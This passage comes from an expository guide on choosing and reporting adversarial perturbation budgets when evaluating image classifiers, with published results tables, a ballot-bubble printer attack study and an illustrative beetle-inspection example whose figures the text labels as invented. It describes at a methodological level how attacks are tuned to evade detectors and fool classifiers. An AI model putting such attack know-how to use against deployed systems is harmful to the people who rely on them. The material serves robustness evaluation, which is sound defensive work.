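Redgrave and Czajka want evaluators to give more weight to small budgets. They point out that people overlook small perturbations, and they argue that visible noise helps people explain a model's mistake. An operator who sees that a misclassified picture is grainy can work out what went wrong and learn from it. If the perturbation is 1/255, the same mistake seems to have no cause.

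Their own defence, a form of adversarial training that leaves the most informative parts of each training image unperturbed, shows how much the emphasis matters. The table compares its accuracy (in per cent) with that of two standard methods, using a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.98 | 47.05 | 40.75 | 29.83 | 14.76 |
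| TRADES | 54.76 | 47.30 | 41.20 | 30.63 | 15.54 |
| Redgrave and Czajka's method | 58.97 | 50.46 | 42.67 | 29.14 | 11.79 |

The new method is best at 1/255 and 2/255 and worst at 4/255 and 8/255. Emphasising small perturbations therefore favours its inventors here, although on CIFAR-10 the same network did best with their method at all four sizes. Because Redgrave and Czajka report the results for every size, readers who care more about large perturbations can reach their own conclusion.

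A single agreed epsilon gives researchers a target to train for, although its supporters can argue that papers would not be comparable if everyone emphasised the budgets that suited their own method. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of two models, one trained on MNIST and the other on a similar set of clothing pictures, change slope at about the epsilon used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the boundaries between classes just beyond that point. A model like this could score well at the agreed value and do much worse slightly above it, and reporting a curve instead of a single figure would reveal the drop.

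Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of accuracy against epsilon, extended until the attack succeeds on every image. Risse and colleagues agree, but warn that curves for large models take a great deal of computation. Of the 22 then-recent conference papers they surveyed, 12 gave results for a single epsilon and only five examined the effect of epsilon in depth. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed for a curve by using a minimum-norm attack, which needs only one run. They also tune the attack to each model, because default settings often make a model look more robust than it is.

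Risse and colleagues point out that when two curves cross, someone still has to decide whether the sizes below or above the crossing matter more. The three positions disagree about which number should be the headline, but they are otherwise compatible in practice, since a paper can print a curve, mark the customary value on it and discuss the small sizes separately.

Carlini and colleagues write that the purpose of an evaluation should shape its method, which offers a way to choose the epsilon for the headline accuracy. The customary epsilon should be used to measure progress across the field, but judging whether a particular system is safe from attackers calls for a value that fits that system, which may be smaller or larger.

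### A budget chosen by experts

When no customary epsilon exists, evaluators can ask people who know the system. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, did this for classifiers that read ballot bubbles. In their scenario, an attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds noise to blank bubbles so that the classifier counts them as votes. The noise must be too faint to make a voter think someone has marked or tampered with the ballot.

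Six US election security experts looked at printed ballot bubbles altered by six kinds of attack, each at six sizes, and chose the imperceptible sizes by majority vote. They chose 16/255 for l-infinity (the next size on the list was 32/255), 2 for l2 and 20 for l1. Changing each of a bubble image's 2,000 grey pixels by 16/255 gives an l2 size of 2.8 and an l1 size of 125. The experts' l2 choice is close to that converted value, but their l1 choice is far below it. This is a good reason to judge each norm by eye instead of converting one budget into another.

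The panel looked at printed bubbles, which is what voters would see. But a panel of six is small, and Kamal and colleagues don't report how the votes split or how often the experts suspected clean bubbles. Security experts who are looking for noise may be harder to fool than voters, which would make 16/255 a cautious choice.

Printing also changed which attacks worked. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers at the panel's budgets, before and after the images were printed and scanned.

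| Classifier | l-infinity, digital | l-infinity, printed | l1, digital | l1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled in, so an accuracy of 50% can mean that a classifier gets every blank bubble wrong, which is the attacker's goal. On the digital images, the l-infinity attack defeats VGG-16 and ResNet-20 completely, but after printing it has no effect on either. An evaluator who measured only the digital files would have picked the wrong attack as the main threat to VGG-16.

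### Choosing epsilon for a beetle classifier

This example, with invented figures, shows how an evaluator could choose epsilon for a particular system. A port uses a classifier to spot banned beetles. An inspector photographs each beetle found in a shipment, and the classifier labels it "banned" or "harmless". A clerk who has the beetle but can't identify species looks at the photograph before releasing the shipment.

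The evaluator begins with the threat model, in which a smuggler with access to the server that stores the photographs wants the classifier to label a banned beetle "harmless". The smuggler knows the classifier and the port's noise detector in full and can edit every pixel of the stored 224×224 image. Swapping in a photograph of another beetle wouldn't work, because the clerk would notice the mismatch. An l-infinity limit suits this attacker, who needs faint noise across the whole picture.

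Next, the evaluator measures the epsilon at which the correct answer starts to change and the epsilon at which the noise becomes noticeable. Entomologists identify the beetles in a random mix of clean and attacked photographs, without a time limit. Clerks check the same photographs for visible noise at their usual screens and speed, and the detector also checks them. The evaluator computes the attacks on the classifier that the port actually uses, because perturbations computed against a robust model can make a photograph look like another class. The evaluator also designs the attacks to evade the detector.

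| Size | Entomologists wrong | Clerks flag | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 1/255 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 2/255 | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 15% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 3% | 45% | 30% |
| 16/255 | 4% | 85% | 90% |
| 32/255 | 19% | 99% | 100% |

The entomologists' answers hardly change up to 16/255, so larger perturbations are unsuitable for testing the classifier. The port decided beforehand to treat an attack as practical if inspection stops fewer than a quarter of the altered photographs. At 4/255, the clerks and the detector together stop at most 21%, but at 8/255 the clerks alone stop 45%, so 4/255 is the largest suitable value.

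The main epsilon should also fall in the range where attacks still give different results. The evaluator therefore runs two attacks, A and B, on the same 1,000 photographs of banned beetles. Both use the l-infinity norm, the same epsilon and 2,000 forward or backward passes per photograph. Doubling the passes hardly changes the results, so neither attack is failing just because it has too few passes. The baseline is random noise that moves every value up or down by the full epsilon.

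The evaluator saves every altered photograph as an 8-bit file, reloads it, then measures the perturbation and records the classifier's output on that version. Rounding can undo an attack that only just succeeded. It can also push the perturbation over the limit if epsilon isn't a whole number of steps. If epsilon is 7.9 steps, a change of that size rounds up to 8. If the port's software compressed or resized photographs, the evaluator would run them through that software before testing the classifier.

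A report might present the results like this. The figures are the percentages of banned-beetle photographs that the classifier still labels "banned". In the last column, a photograph counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks.

| Epsilon | Random noise | Attack B | Attack A | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| 1/255 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
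| 2/255 | 91.9 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 72.9 |
| 4/255 (main) | 91.5 | 57.4 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| 8/255 | 90.2 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| 16/255 | 85.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 128/255 (check on the attacks) | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The notes below the table should give the norm, the image size, the attacker's knowledge and the number of passes, and say that the results come from saved files. They should also give the rate at which the classifier wrongly labels harmless beetles "banned", because a useless classifier that labels every beetle "banned" would score 100% in every row.

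An epsilon of 4/255 is a good choice for comparing the two attacks because the classifier's accuracy differs between them by 9.3 points, compared with 0.6 at 1/255 and 1.3 at 16/255. At 4/255, 98 photographs fool the classifier only under attack A, and 5 only under attack B. Both attacks were tested on the same photographs, so chance can't plausibly explain this difference. Random noise lowers accuracy by only half a point, so the larger drop under attack comes from the design of the perturbations.

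Robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 47.6%, down from 92.0% on clean photographs. At least one attack succeeds on 444 of the 920 photographs the classifier originally got right, or 48.3%. A minimum-norm attack can fill in the curve of robust accuracy between the values of epsilon in the table.

In this example, the main epsilon, 4/255, is also the customary one for ImageNet. If it had been 3/255, the table should still have included 4/255 for comparison with other work. If the port had no clerk, the smuggler could substitute a photograph of a harmless beetle, and no choice of epsilon would make the test realistic.

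### Common reporting errors

Many errors come from accepting a software default. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which studies the internal workings of image classifiers, reports results from four attacks at a toolkit's default epsilon of 8/255 and lists this as a limitation. A larger epsilon directly affects one of the quantities it measures, so the results might not hold at other sizes. Repeating the main experiment at one other value helps. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats the comparison at 8/255, where the robust models are slightly less accurate on clean images.

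A default epsilon can also be far too large for the models being tested. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) treats 1/255 as a large budget for its image models and finds useful differences between them at 0.375/255. An 8-bit image file can't store a perturbation that small, so a result at that size describes the model's sensitivity, not a practical attack.

Averaging accuracy over attacks makes a model look safer than it is. If one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can run both always succeeds. Croce and colleagues criticise DEEPSEC for reporting such averages. Carlini and colleagues advise counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. They also warn against quoting a defence's original accuracy after a later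 attack has lowered it. If the original paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the correct baseline is 80%.

Authors can also mislead readers by choosing the main epsilon after seeing the results. In the CIFAR-100 comparison above, one method appears better at 2/255 and the other at 8/255. Authors can prevent this by fixing the main value and their reason for it before the final experiments. Reporting results at the other sizes also lets readers check whether the conclusion depends on the choice of epsilon.
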